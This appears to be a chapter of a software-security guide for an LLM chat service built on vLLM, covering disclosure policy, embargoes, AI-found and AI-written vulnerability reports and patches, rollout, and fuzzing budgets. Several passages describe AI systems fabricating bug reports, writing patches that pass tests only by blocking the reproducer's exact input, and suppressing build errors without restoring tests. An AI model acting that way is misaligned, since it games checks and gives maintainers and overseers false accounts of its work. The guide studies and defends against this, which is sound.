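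Some reports have to go to whoever packaged the code. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a US power company that asked the developers of curl, a widely used tool and library for network transfers, to update a vulnerable copy of the library on its Windows machines. The developers could not help, because only the people who built that copy knew how to replace it safely. The copy of OpenSSL inside opencv-python-headless has the same problem.

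### vLLM's disclosure policy

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw to the maintainers privately and withholds the details until a fix is ready. This period of secrecy is called an embargo. For vLLM, the finder fills in a private form on GitHub. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* names a team of four who triage the report, analyse it with the reporter and the maintainers, and draft the advisory. The project releases the fix first and tries to publish the advisory soon after.

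The severity decides how much of this work is private. In June 2026, vLLM's security policy set out four levels.

| Severity | Usual CVSS score | Example | Where developers write the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0 or more | An outsider with no account runs code on the server | Private copy of the repository |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | Code execution that is possible only in a multi-machine setup | Private copy of the repository |
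| Moderate | 4.0–6.9 | Denial of service | Public pull request |
| Low | Below 4.0 | Side channels, such as timing leaks | Public pull request |

A pull request is a proposed code change, and anyone can read a public one. According to the policy, moderate- and low-severity flaws need no embargo because they do not allow code execution or a serious data breach, and public review speeds up the fix. The team can make exceptions, for example when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

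The project may also warn selected organisations by private email, typically a few days before a release. Sidhpurwala (2025) announced this scheme in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, when only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. Companies that use vLLM can now apply too if they have a large internal deployment, an established security team or a record of regular contributions. The chat service's company should apply. It could lose its place if it released a fix or any other information early, so it should ask beforehand whether it may run an embargoed fix on its own servers.

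These severity levels fit the chat service poorly. vLLM would probably rate a timing leak between tenants as low and a request that stops the engine as moderate, so attackers could read the proposed fix for either before any release included it. In May 2026, Red Hat Bugzilla recorded a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM 0.19.0 that already had a public exploit, although the pull request to fix it had not yet been accepted. The team therefore needs to watch vLLM's pull requests as well as its advisories.

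### The argument over embargoes

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, argued that AI had made this period much shorter. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account of sharing a patch for public discussion. Developers would normally take a few days over such a patch and release it within a week or two. About ten minutes after this one appeared, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that probed for that kind of flaw.

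Scanners send similar probes to public websites all the time, so the ten minutes would be stronger evidence alongside a count of probes from the day before. Madhavapeddy's other result is more convincing. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces his report that his own AI agents found the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. He could have used it before the public patch existed. An attacker would still need that rough idea, which an embargo is meant to withhold.

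In April, the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley had gone further, writing that he was tempted to assume that if one researcher can find a flaw with a language model, others easily can too, which would make an embargo pointless (Openwall, 2026). He also thought that nobody should use a language model to write the patch or advisory for an embargoed flaw. He warned that the companies running these models may train on what users type (quoted in Greg, 2026). The no-retention contract that Czarniak recommends would reduce that risk.

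Embargoed flaws can also become public early. In *vulnerability embargos are dead*, Jericho (2026) describes a Linux kernel embargo that failed in May because the fix was visible in public code. A researcher saw the commit, which others had already noticed, and published the flaw.

A PHP case in autumn 2026 supports arguments both for and against embargoes. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz found a flaw with the help of AI models and reported it on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released a fix on 21 October. Exploits had begun circulating the night before, after what Willison calls a leak in the disclosure process. The 58-day embargo therefore seems to have held until its last day, and without it the exploits might have circulated for weeks. But anyone with similar AI models could have found the flaw in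 that time, and nobody can be sure that no one did.

Shorter embargoes would reduce that risk. curl received a report of a severe flaw on 15 September and released the fix on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned. Its disclosure policy allows a private fix to enter the public code no more than 48 hours before release and gives distributors at most seven days' notice.

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, much as vLLM does. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reports that whenever the project announces fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for anything the fixes missed. He would rather have that scrutiny before a release. He accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit these flaws.

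Short embargoes still seem worthwhile for severe flaws, provided no public code or discussion hints at the problem. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy himself calls for faster patching and releases. The chat service's repair deadline therefore runs from the first public clue, which may be a pull request rather than an advisory.

### What curl's maintainers had to read

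curl paid rewards for vulnerability reports from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000. It ended because people were submitting reports that AI had invented. One example in Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, named a function that did not exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened.

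The invented reports had almost disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports kept rising. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that more than one report was arriving a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summarises an earlier post of his, which gives the confirmation rate for spring 2026.

| Period | Reports, relative to 2024 | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
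|---|---|---|
| 2024 and before | 1 (in 2024) | Above 15% |
| 2025 | 2 to 2.5 | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 | 15–16% |

The confirmation rate had recovered, but the maintainers had several times as many reports to read and real vulnerabilities to repair. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer because they are harder to dismiss. Fixing a vulnerability is usually quick. In July, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest.

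Many of the other reports describe real but harmless faults. For most of 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs. If 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities, roughly two fifths were neither, although the two figures cover slightly different periods.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five of them to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards. So 91% of the reports identified a real fault, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which probably explains some of the drop from the spring rate. The maintainers can't ignore the scanner's reports, because the scanner also found the severe flaw that curl repaired in October.

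Other projects are under similar pressure. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, received about 20 vulnerability reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. Risky Bulletin's *mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported in May that more than 1,500 serious flaws found with Anthropic's Mythos model had been confirmed, but only about 100 had patches.

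### What to put in a report

Since assessment takes most of the maintainers' time, a good report does as much of that work as possible in advance. Stenberg, in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, asks for a short opening written by a person, a reproducer, a proposed patch and the affected versions. For the adapter flaw, the chat service's report to vLLM should contain the following:

- **A few sentences on the flaw and its consequences.** For example: "An adapter with very large dimensions makes this kernel write outside its memory. On a server that accepts customers' adapters, one customer can corrupt another's data." Stenberg's view is that a reporter who can't write such a paragraph doesn't yet understand the flaw.
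- **The attacker, the boundary and the project's own rules.** vLLM advises against letting untrusted people load adapters, so the report should acknowledge this and explain why the flaw still matters. AI tools can help with this check. Nesbitt, in *Not a Security Issue*, found that scanners which had read curl's written policy correctly set aside many results as ordinary bugs.
- **A reproducer that runs on an unmodified release**, with the GPU model, driver and settings. The maintainers can turn it into a permanent test. It must not contain customers' data or internal addresses.
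- **The tested version and the earliest affected one**, which bisection can supply.
- **A proposed patch.** Stenberg considers one that is 80% right still valuable, and the MDASH pilot also sent maintainers specific repairs.
- **A named contact** who will answer questions for several weeks. If the team has ten findings, this person should ask how vLLM wants to receive them before sending any.

### Patches written by AI

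An AI agent can now write a patch for a few dollars. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested how often such patches work and named the failures FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

The researchers chose six severe vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. One of the researchers explains in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that all six were less than two months old, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training.

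The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. For each vulnerability, the researchers ran every combination of three environments and nine prompts 20 times, producing 540 patches per model. The total was 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else important. Another 20.1% removed it but damaged the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

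Carefully checked information about the flaw and how to fix it raised the clean-fix rate only a little, to 31%, while wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix lowered it to 15%. A team should therefore confirm the cause before asking for a patch, but it can't rely on an accurate description to produce a clean fix.

More than a third of the patches that did remove the vulnerability were fragile because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for instance, both models often filtered certain characters out of user input, when the correct repair was to replace the unsafe component that evaluated the input. For the ShadowMQ flaw, a comparable patch would reject some malicious pickle messages instead of replacing pickle with a safer format.

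eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Keith Hoodlet, who leads the research group, as saying that only about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause. He probably meant 17% of all patches, because removing a third of the 26% leaves about 17%.

Each attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, each clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11, plus the cost of identifying which patches are clean.

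The study probably understates what a careful team could achieve. The six flaws were hard, success varied widely between them, and none was in an inference engine. After publication, the researchers heard that their cost limits and default tool settings might have limited the agents' performance. Newer models may also do better. The results are still a good reason not to merge an AI patch without checking it.

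### Testing and reviewing a patch

The basic check is a test that reproduces the flaw, failing before the patch and passing after it. The team runs the test on the old code, applies only the patch, and runs it again. If the test doesn't fail on the old code, a pass on the new code isn't evidence that the patch worked. The agent that writes the patch should not be able to edit the test.

Many of the bad patches in 1Password's study could pass such a test.

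| Outcome in the study | Share | Would the patch pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 26.0% | Yes |
| Complete fix that damages other behaviour | 20.1% | Yes, because the test checks only the flaw |
| Flaw remains, new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% | Yes, if the patch blocks the reproducer's exact input |

Suppose the adapter flaw comes from counting elements in a 32-bit integer, and the reproducer uses an adapter with 2,147,483,648 elements. A patch that rejects only that exact size passes the test, but an adapter with one more element still triggers the flaw. A patch that rejects every adapter above a million elements also passes, but it prevents customers from loading valid files. The correct repair is probably to count elements in a 64-bit integer.

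The team can catch both bad patches with a few more tests. It can vary the reproducer's sizes and number types, load a collection of real adapters to check that they still work, and run the project's full test suite. A few hours of fuzzing, starting from the reproducer, may find another way to trigger the flaw or a new flaw in the patch. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to verify patches by running them rather than reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers.

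A reviewer can judge what the software is supposed to do. In the scan of curl, one finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have replaced correct code with code that had the vulnerability described in the finding. A test based on the same misunderstanding would have failed before the patch and passed after it. A reviewer should also ask whether the patch removes the dangerous operation or only one route to it, and whether the fix belongs in a different component. For the adapter flaw, a size limit in the company's adapter checker might be a sensible addition, but the kernel would still need to be fixed.

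### Putting the fix on the GPU machines

While vLLM prepares a release, the chat service needs an interim mitigation, such as a size limit on uploaded adapters or a pause on new uploads. Each mitigation needs an owner who will remove it later. If the flaw is under embargo, the notice to customers should name only the unavailable feature, since Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough description.

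In a staged rollout, the team updates the engine on one server, then a small group, then the rest. Updating every server at once would interrupt the service and could spread a faulty release everywhere. A staged rollout is slow on GPU servers because each one has to finish its current requests, load a large model and warm up. Suppose the company has 200 servers and each takes 12 minutes. Updating ten at a time takes four hours and needs 5% spare capacity, while updating 40 at a time takes one hour but removes 20% of capacity. Machines that run one model together should be updated as a group, because different vLLM versions may use incompatible internal messages.

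A partly finished rollout gives little protection on its own. If 95% of the servers have the fix and the gateway picks a server at random for each request, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of reaching an unpatched one. The mitigation therefore has to stay in place until every server has the fix, unless the gateway sends requests that use customers' adapters only to patched servers.

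The first group has to run long enough to reveal problems. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 requests. A server that handles two requests a second needs more than four hours to process that many, while ten such servers need 25 minutes.

The team sends a fixed set of prompts to the old and new versions and compares their outputs. Some answers will differ because of rounding, so GRIEF's log-probability rule is more useful than an exact comparison. The safety-filter test and the search for other tenants' random codes should also run at this stage.

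**Latency.** The team compares the wait for the first token on updated servers and on servers not yet updated, at the same time of day. It should look at the slowest 1% of requests as well as the median. A restarted server has an empty KV cache, so the comparison should begin after the cache has filled. A security fix may add checks that slow the engine a little, so the team should decide beforehand how much delay it will accept.

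If the new version fails these checks, the safest image to roll back to is the old version with only the security fix added, built and tested before the rollout starts. Without that image, the team has to keep the mitigation ready for as long as it might roll back.

The last step is to prove that the running software changed. The script that compares the digests of running images confirms this for the engine. For a library or driver on the host, the script should also check that each process started after the update, because a process can keep using the old library until it restarts. If the inventory lists 200 servers and only 197 respond, the finding stays open until someone has checked the other three. The team also takes one updated server of each type out of service and runs the reproducer on it. Finally, the team checks the template that creates new servers when traffic rises, since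 an old image there would bring the flaw back.

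## Setting the testing budget and measuring what is missed

Fuzzing finds nothing on most nights, so whoever pays for the chat service's test machines will eventually ask why they run every night. The team will need a better justification than the number of flaws it found last month.

### What a million fuzzing sessions found

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects, each with at least 365 coverage reports. A session is usually one day's fuzzing of one project. The researchers calculated the share of projects in which the first session found a bug, then the share in which the second did, and so on.

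| Session | Projects in which it found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions | 2.19% (median) |

Fuzzing mostly finds old bugs at first, so the first few days spent on a component that nobody has fuzzed before, such as the chat service's adapter checker, are likely to be the most productive in the whole testing budget.

Fuzzing is worth continuing even though only 2.19% of sessions find a bug. With one session a day, that amounts to about eight bug-finding days a year for an average project. If every day has the same chance, a fuzzer that is working properly has a 51% chance of finding nothing in 30 days and a 14% chance of finding nothing in 90. A month without findings is therefore no reason to stop, but after a quarter without any, somebody should check that the fuzzer still works.

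The average may hide large differences, since a few busy projects could account for many of the later finds. The study counts a harmless crash the same as a serious vulnerability. It also counts sessions rather than machine hours, which OSS-Fuzz does not publish, so its results don't show how long a session should last.

Shirai and colleagues recommend a larger testing budget during the first 25 sessions and after large code changes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) found a burst of bugs in the first days after developers updated a fuzz target. The chat service could give each new or rewritten fuzz target extra fuzzing time for the first month.

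### Why coverage can fall while testing is healthy

One way to judge the quiet months is by coverage, the share of code that fuzzing executes. Shirai and colleagues found no trend in coverage within a typical project, although the median across all 878 projects rose steadily with the session number. This may be partly because only the older projects have reached their 2,000th session, so the later medians describe a different group of projects from the earlier ones.

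Coverage is the share of code that fuzzing executes, so it can fall as the codebase grows, even if the fuzzer is testing more code than before. Suppose fuzzing executes 40,000 of the 50,000 lines in an engine, or 80%. If developers add 10,000 lines and fuzzing executes 4,000 of them, coverage drops to 44,000 of 60,000 lines, or 73%.

The encryption library mbedtls is a more worrying case. Its code grew steadily while the number of executed lines hardly changed, so the tests still reached the old code but probably missed much of the new code. The coverage percentage falls in both cases, so the team should record total lines and executed lines separately.

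Reported coverage can change just because the way it is measured has changed. Görz and colleagues describe a 255-line project whose coverage fell by 93% when its report began to include two outside libraries totaling 42,000 lines.

Coverage fell in 28% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Shirai and colleagues think large code changes are the likely reason, since they can both lower coverage and introduce bugs.

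### Predicting which days need more fuzzing

A fixed nightly budget allots the same testing time whether someone corrected a comment or rewrote the scheduler that day. Kato and colleagues built RAISE, a system that tries to identify risky days and give them extra sessions.

Kato and colleagues studied 15 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz. Their data cover 15,210 project-days, each being one day's changes to one project. On 347 of those days (2.28%), developers introduced a vulnerability that fuzzing later found. The model uses 77 facts about the changes, such as their size and the developers' experience, and 11 measures of coverage. The researchers trained it on 14 projects at a time and tested it on the remaining one.

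The best version of the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.74, which means it gives a randomly chosen risky day a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary day 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught about two thirds of the risky days, but because risky days are so rare, only about 6% of the days it flagged were risky.

False warnings waste machine time rather than people's time, so the model could still be useful. Kato and colleagues simulated several rules for deciding how many extra sessions a flagged day should get. One simple rule gives every flagged day the median number of sessions that past flaws in other projects had needed. The rule that used the least machine time predicts the number from how many lines changed.

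| | Same number for every flagged day | Number based on lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sessions | 35,925 | 11,084 |
| Flaws found, out of 968 | 209 | 121 |
| Extra sessions per flaw | 171.9 | 91.6 |

The second rule uses half as many sessions per flaw but finds 88 fewer flaws. The first rule needs another 24,841 sessions to find those 88, or 282 each. If a session takes ten minutes on a cheap machine, each additional flaw takes 47 hours of machine time, which many companies would gladly pay for.

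Both rules act on the same warnings, so the comparison shows only that adjusting the number of sessions to the size of the change helps. It doesn't show that predicting risky days saves anything over adding sessions to every day.

The simulation also assumes that extra sessions can replace waiting. If OSS-Fuzz took 50 days to find a flaw, the simulation counts 50 extra sessions on the first day as enough to find it. But extra sessions can't find a flaw that requires a fuzz target nobody has added yet. Fuzzing also eventually found all 968 flaws in the study, so the results don't cover flaws that fuzzing never finds.

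These results apply even less directly to the chat service. They mainly concern memory corruption, while the flaws in vLLM's Python code include request forgery, unsafe deserialisation and lost cache salts, which usually don't crash anything. Many of the model's inputs count features of C and C++ syntax. The coverage figures are for code that runs on CPUs, and measuring coverage inside a GPU kernel needs a tool like NVIDIA's cuFuzz, which is much slower. At 64 commits a day, a warning that today's changes to vLLM are risky would leave a lot of code to check.

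For now, the chat service would do better to give larger changes more fuzzing, which is the basic idea of the rule that takes the fewest resources. It can record how many nights each flaw took to find and fit its own rule once it has data on a few dozen flaws.

### A monthly budget for the chat service

The pipeline already has triggers for each kind of test. The budget below gives an amount for each trigger, using invented volumes and assumed prices of $0.20 an hour for an ordinary machine and $3 an hour for a GPU.

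| Tier | Machine time in a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short checks: 600 changes, each tested for ten minutes on four machines | 400 machine-hours | $80 |
| Nightly runs: eight hours on ten machines and four GPUs | 2,400 machine-hours and 960 GPU-hours | $3,360 |
| Release sweeps: three engine releases, each tested for a day on an eight-GPU server | 576 GPU-hours | $1,728 |
| Agent sweeps: one every two months, when a better model appears | $4,000 per sweep | $2,000 |
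| Reserve for new fuzz targets, large changes and new advisories | As needed | $1,000 |
| Total | | $8,168 |

The short checks cost almost nothing because they don't use GPUs, so the limit is how long developers will wait. Running them for twenty minutes instead of ten would add only $80 a month, but developers would wait twice as long for every change. In a survey by Wolff and colleagues, 33 of 44 practitioners said they would add fuzzing to their automated build and release process, mostly on each commit or every night.

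Nightly runs take the largest share of the budget, and most of that goes to GPUs. If money is short, the team can save $1,440 a month by running the GPU fuzz targets every second night, while the ordinary machines continue every night. It should keep the release sweeps, because a new engine version can replace thousands of lines of code at once and only these sweeps use a full-size model.

An agent sweep should include at least two runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, a 2026 study of AI-driven vulnerability searches, compared pairs of runs by the same model. On average, a single run found about 68% to 91% of the confirmed flaws that the two runs found together. A second run also lets testers estimate what both runs missed.

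Engineers' time costs more than the machines. Spending 60 hours a week on findings at $100 an hour costs about $26,000 a month. When the backlog of confirmed findings is already growing, another GPU will mostly add to it, and the money would be better spent on repairs.

### Testing the tests with planted flaws

Recall, the share of existing flaws that a search finds, is the obvious measure of the search, but calculating it requires a complete list of the chat service's flaws, which nobody has. The available substitutes each measure something narrower.

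The most direct way to estimate what the pipeline misses is to plant flaws in a private copy of the code and count how many it finds. If it finds 30 of 40, its recall on those flaws is 75%. With so few flaws, the true rate could plausibly be from 59% to 87%. The planted flaws should cover the service's main boundaries. For example, one could drop a cache salt, another could shorten an integer in a kernel, and a third could remove the address check from an image loader.

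The result depends on how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. People tend to plant mistakes they already know about, which are also the ones their tools look for. An alternative is to scan an old version of a program and count how many of its later-disclosed flaws the scan finds, as Wu and colleagues did with Pillow. Those flaws are real, but an AI model's training data may already include them.

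The number of plants in each file also affects the score. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with known numbers of vulnerabilities and found that the models tended to stop after reporting a few. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each C file contained one, but only 39% when each contained nine. These are older models, but a team that puts all 40 plants in two files could still get a misleadingly low score. Spreading them out is more realistic, although the score will then be a poor measure of performance on files that do contain many flaws.

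### The chance that the next test finds something new

Planted flaws only test whether the search finds flaws that somebody chose to plant. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to estimate, from the search's own results, how much remains to be found. A biologist catching insects in a forest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't caught yet. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program.

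The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is

s / n

where n is the number of inputs and s is the number of paths that exactly one input took. To see why this works, remove one input from the sample and ask whether the others had already revealed its path. For s of the n inputs, they had not. So a fraction s/n of the inputs revealed something that all the others missed, and the next input should do so about equally often.

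Suppose a fuzz target has run 10 million inputs and 400 paths have appeared exactly once. The estimated rate of discovery is 400 / 10,000,000, or one new path per 25,000 inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, that is one every 25 seconds, so the target is worth running longer. If another target has only ten paths seen once after a billion inputs, the estimate at the same speed is one new path about every 28 hours, and the team could move some of its machines elsewhere.

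The estimate concerns the next input and doesn't measure how many flaws are left. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They apply the formula to user reports to estimate the chance that the next user meets an unseen defect. A fuzzer's inputs can't provide that figure, because they reflect the fuzzer's random choices rather than how people use the program.

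Their paper calls s/n an upper bound, but this is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of trials, so a team that wants a safe limit has to add a margin.

The formula assumes that inputs are independent, while a coverage-guided fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier successes. Böhme tested the method on six programs and found that it still worked reasonably well. But Shirai and colleagues cite later work by Böhme which found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for this kind of fuzzer. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check the reliability of related estimates, which predict how much code a fuzzer can ever reach, so that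 reliability is still an open question.

Paths are also an imperfect proxy for flaws. A kernel may take the same path for a small tensor as for one so large that its element count overflows, so the estimate could approach zero even if the fuzzer has never tried a large tensor.

Most importantly, an attacker may search differently. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient, so it does not cover one who uses a better AI model. The estimate is therefore more useful for dividing machine time between fuzz targets than for declaring the service safe.

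### Overlap between two runs

Two searches of the same code also give a clue to what both missed. Suppose one run finds 40 confirmed flaws, another finds 35, and 20 appear in both. The second run found half of the first run's 40. If it found half of all the flaws, its 35 must be half of 70. In general, the estimate is

first run × second run / shared = 40 × 35 / 20 = 70

The two runs found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different flaws out of an estimated 70, so about 15 remain undiscovered. A standard correction for small counts lowers the estimated total to 69, with a plausible range of about 56 to 83. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing some of the animals. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to gaps in the logs of AI agents.

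That range assumes that the runs are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Suppose the code contains 100 flaws. Each run has a 90% chance of finding each of the 30 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 70 hard ones. On average, each run finds 34 flaws, and 25 of these are found by both runs, almost all of them easy. The formula therefore gives 34 × 34 / 25, or about 46, which is less than half the true number.

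A flaw that neither run can detect does not affect the estimate. In Wu and colleagues' scan of Pillow, most of the flaws disclosed later never reached the language model, so repeating the model's part of the scan would not have revealed them.

High agreement between runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that little remains. In the Snyk study by Tal and colleagues, AI models found 158 flaws that Snyk's own analyser also reported, and 85% of those appeared in all five repeated scans, compared with only 14% of the models' other reports. Some of those other reports were probably false alarms. False alarms that differ from run to run make the estimate of remaining flaws too high rather than too low, because they add to each run's total but not to the overlap. The team should therefore confirm findings before counting them.

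Using two different methods reduces shared blind spots, but both methods have to look for the same kinds of flaw. If a fuzzer finds 40 memory errors and an agent finds 35 flaws, mostly missing access checks, only two flaws might appear in both sets. The formula would then estimate a total of 700 flaws. For the chat service, a sensible comparison would be two agents using models from different companies, both searching the gateway for leaks between tenants. The team should treat the resulting estimate as a rough minimum.

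### Tests that quietly stop working

All these estimates assume that the tests still run. Görz and colleagues followed 342 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz over eight years and found that average coverage barely fell when developers didn't update the fuzz targets, and the rate of finding bugs was stable. But about 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update.

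curl lost about a year of effective fuzzing this way. At the end of 2022, its fuzzing setup could no longer build OpenSSL, so some fuzz targets disappeared. Others still compiled, so the build as a whole appeared to succeed, and the developers resolved the problem only in early 2024. The chat service would have the same problem if its GPU fuzz targets failed to compile while those for the gateway carried on.

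Existing tests can also miss new code. Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, added processor-specific versions of some functions. Arrow runs only the version that suits the machine it is on, so fuzzing never reached the others. An inference engine that selects kernels by GPU model could have the same gap if the test machines have different GPUs from production.

Görz and colleagues examined 322 cases, most of them large drops in coverage. Nearly half involved a corpus that had shrunk sharply or was already tiny. In many of these, the coverage tool had run out of memory or time, and OSS-Fuzz had recorded the partial result as complete. The researchers have since added warnings for such errors, for missing fuzz targets, and for coverage more than 5% below its highest level in the past 30 days. In July 2025, 105 of 1,957 fuzz targets had a warning.

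Complete build failures are easier to notice but more common. Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues (2024), in *My Fuzzers Won't Build*, found that 9.41% of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds between 2017 and 2022 failed. The median project had a lower failure rate of 4.76%. Developers fixed about three quarters of failures within a day, but a few projects' builds stayed broken for months or years.

The true failure rate was probably higher, because Nourry and colleagues excluded 247,644 logs from builds that crashed before downloading the project. Counting those as failures would raise the rate to about 28%, although some may have been quick retries.

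Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* that around 20% of OSS-Fuzz projects stay in a failed state. Their AI agent, FuzzMedic, repaired 62 of 128 broken builds. It also checks that each repair produces fuzz targets that run, because an agent can suppress an error message without restoring the test.

The chat service can catch most of these problems by keeping a fixed list of the fuzz targets that should run each night and raising an alarm when one is missing. Once a week, it can also build each fuzz target against a copy of the code with a planted flaw that is easy to find. If the fuzzer doesn't find the flaw within an hour, the fuzz target needs repair.

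### A few measures, and how people can game them

The number of findings is a poor measure of a security team because it rises both when testing improves and when the code gets worse. A team can also inflate it by splitting one flaw into several records. The measures below are harder to misread, but a team under pressure could still improve each of them without making the service safer.

| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
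|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws found | Plant easy flaws, or tune the tools to last quarter's set | Someone outside the team chooses new ones each quarter |
| Share of listed fuzz targets that ran last night | Remove a broken target from the list, or hide its error | A second person approves removals, and the weekly planted flaw tests the rest |
| Share of newly changed lines that tests executed | Run the lines without checking the results, or exclude difficult files | Report the excluded lines, and plant flaws in the covered ones |
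| Estimated flaws missed by two runs | Repeat the same search with the same model, so that the runs agree | Use different models and publish the settings |
| Time from a flaw's introduction to a deployed fix | Record a later introduction date, or leave old flaws open so that they never enter the average | Use the date from bisection, and report the age of open flaws too |
| Share of repair deadlines met | Mark flaws as unreachable or mitigated to get a later deadline | Require a passing test for each such claim, and recheck a random sample |
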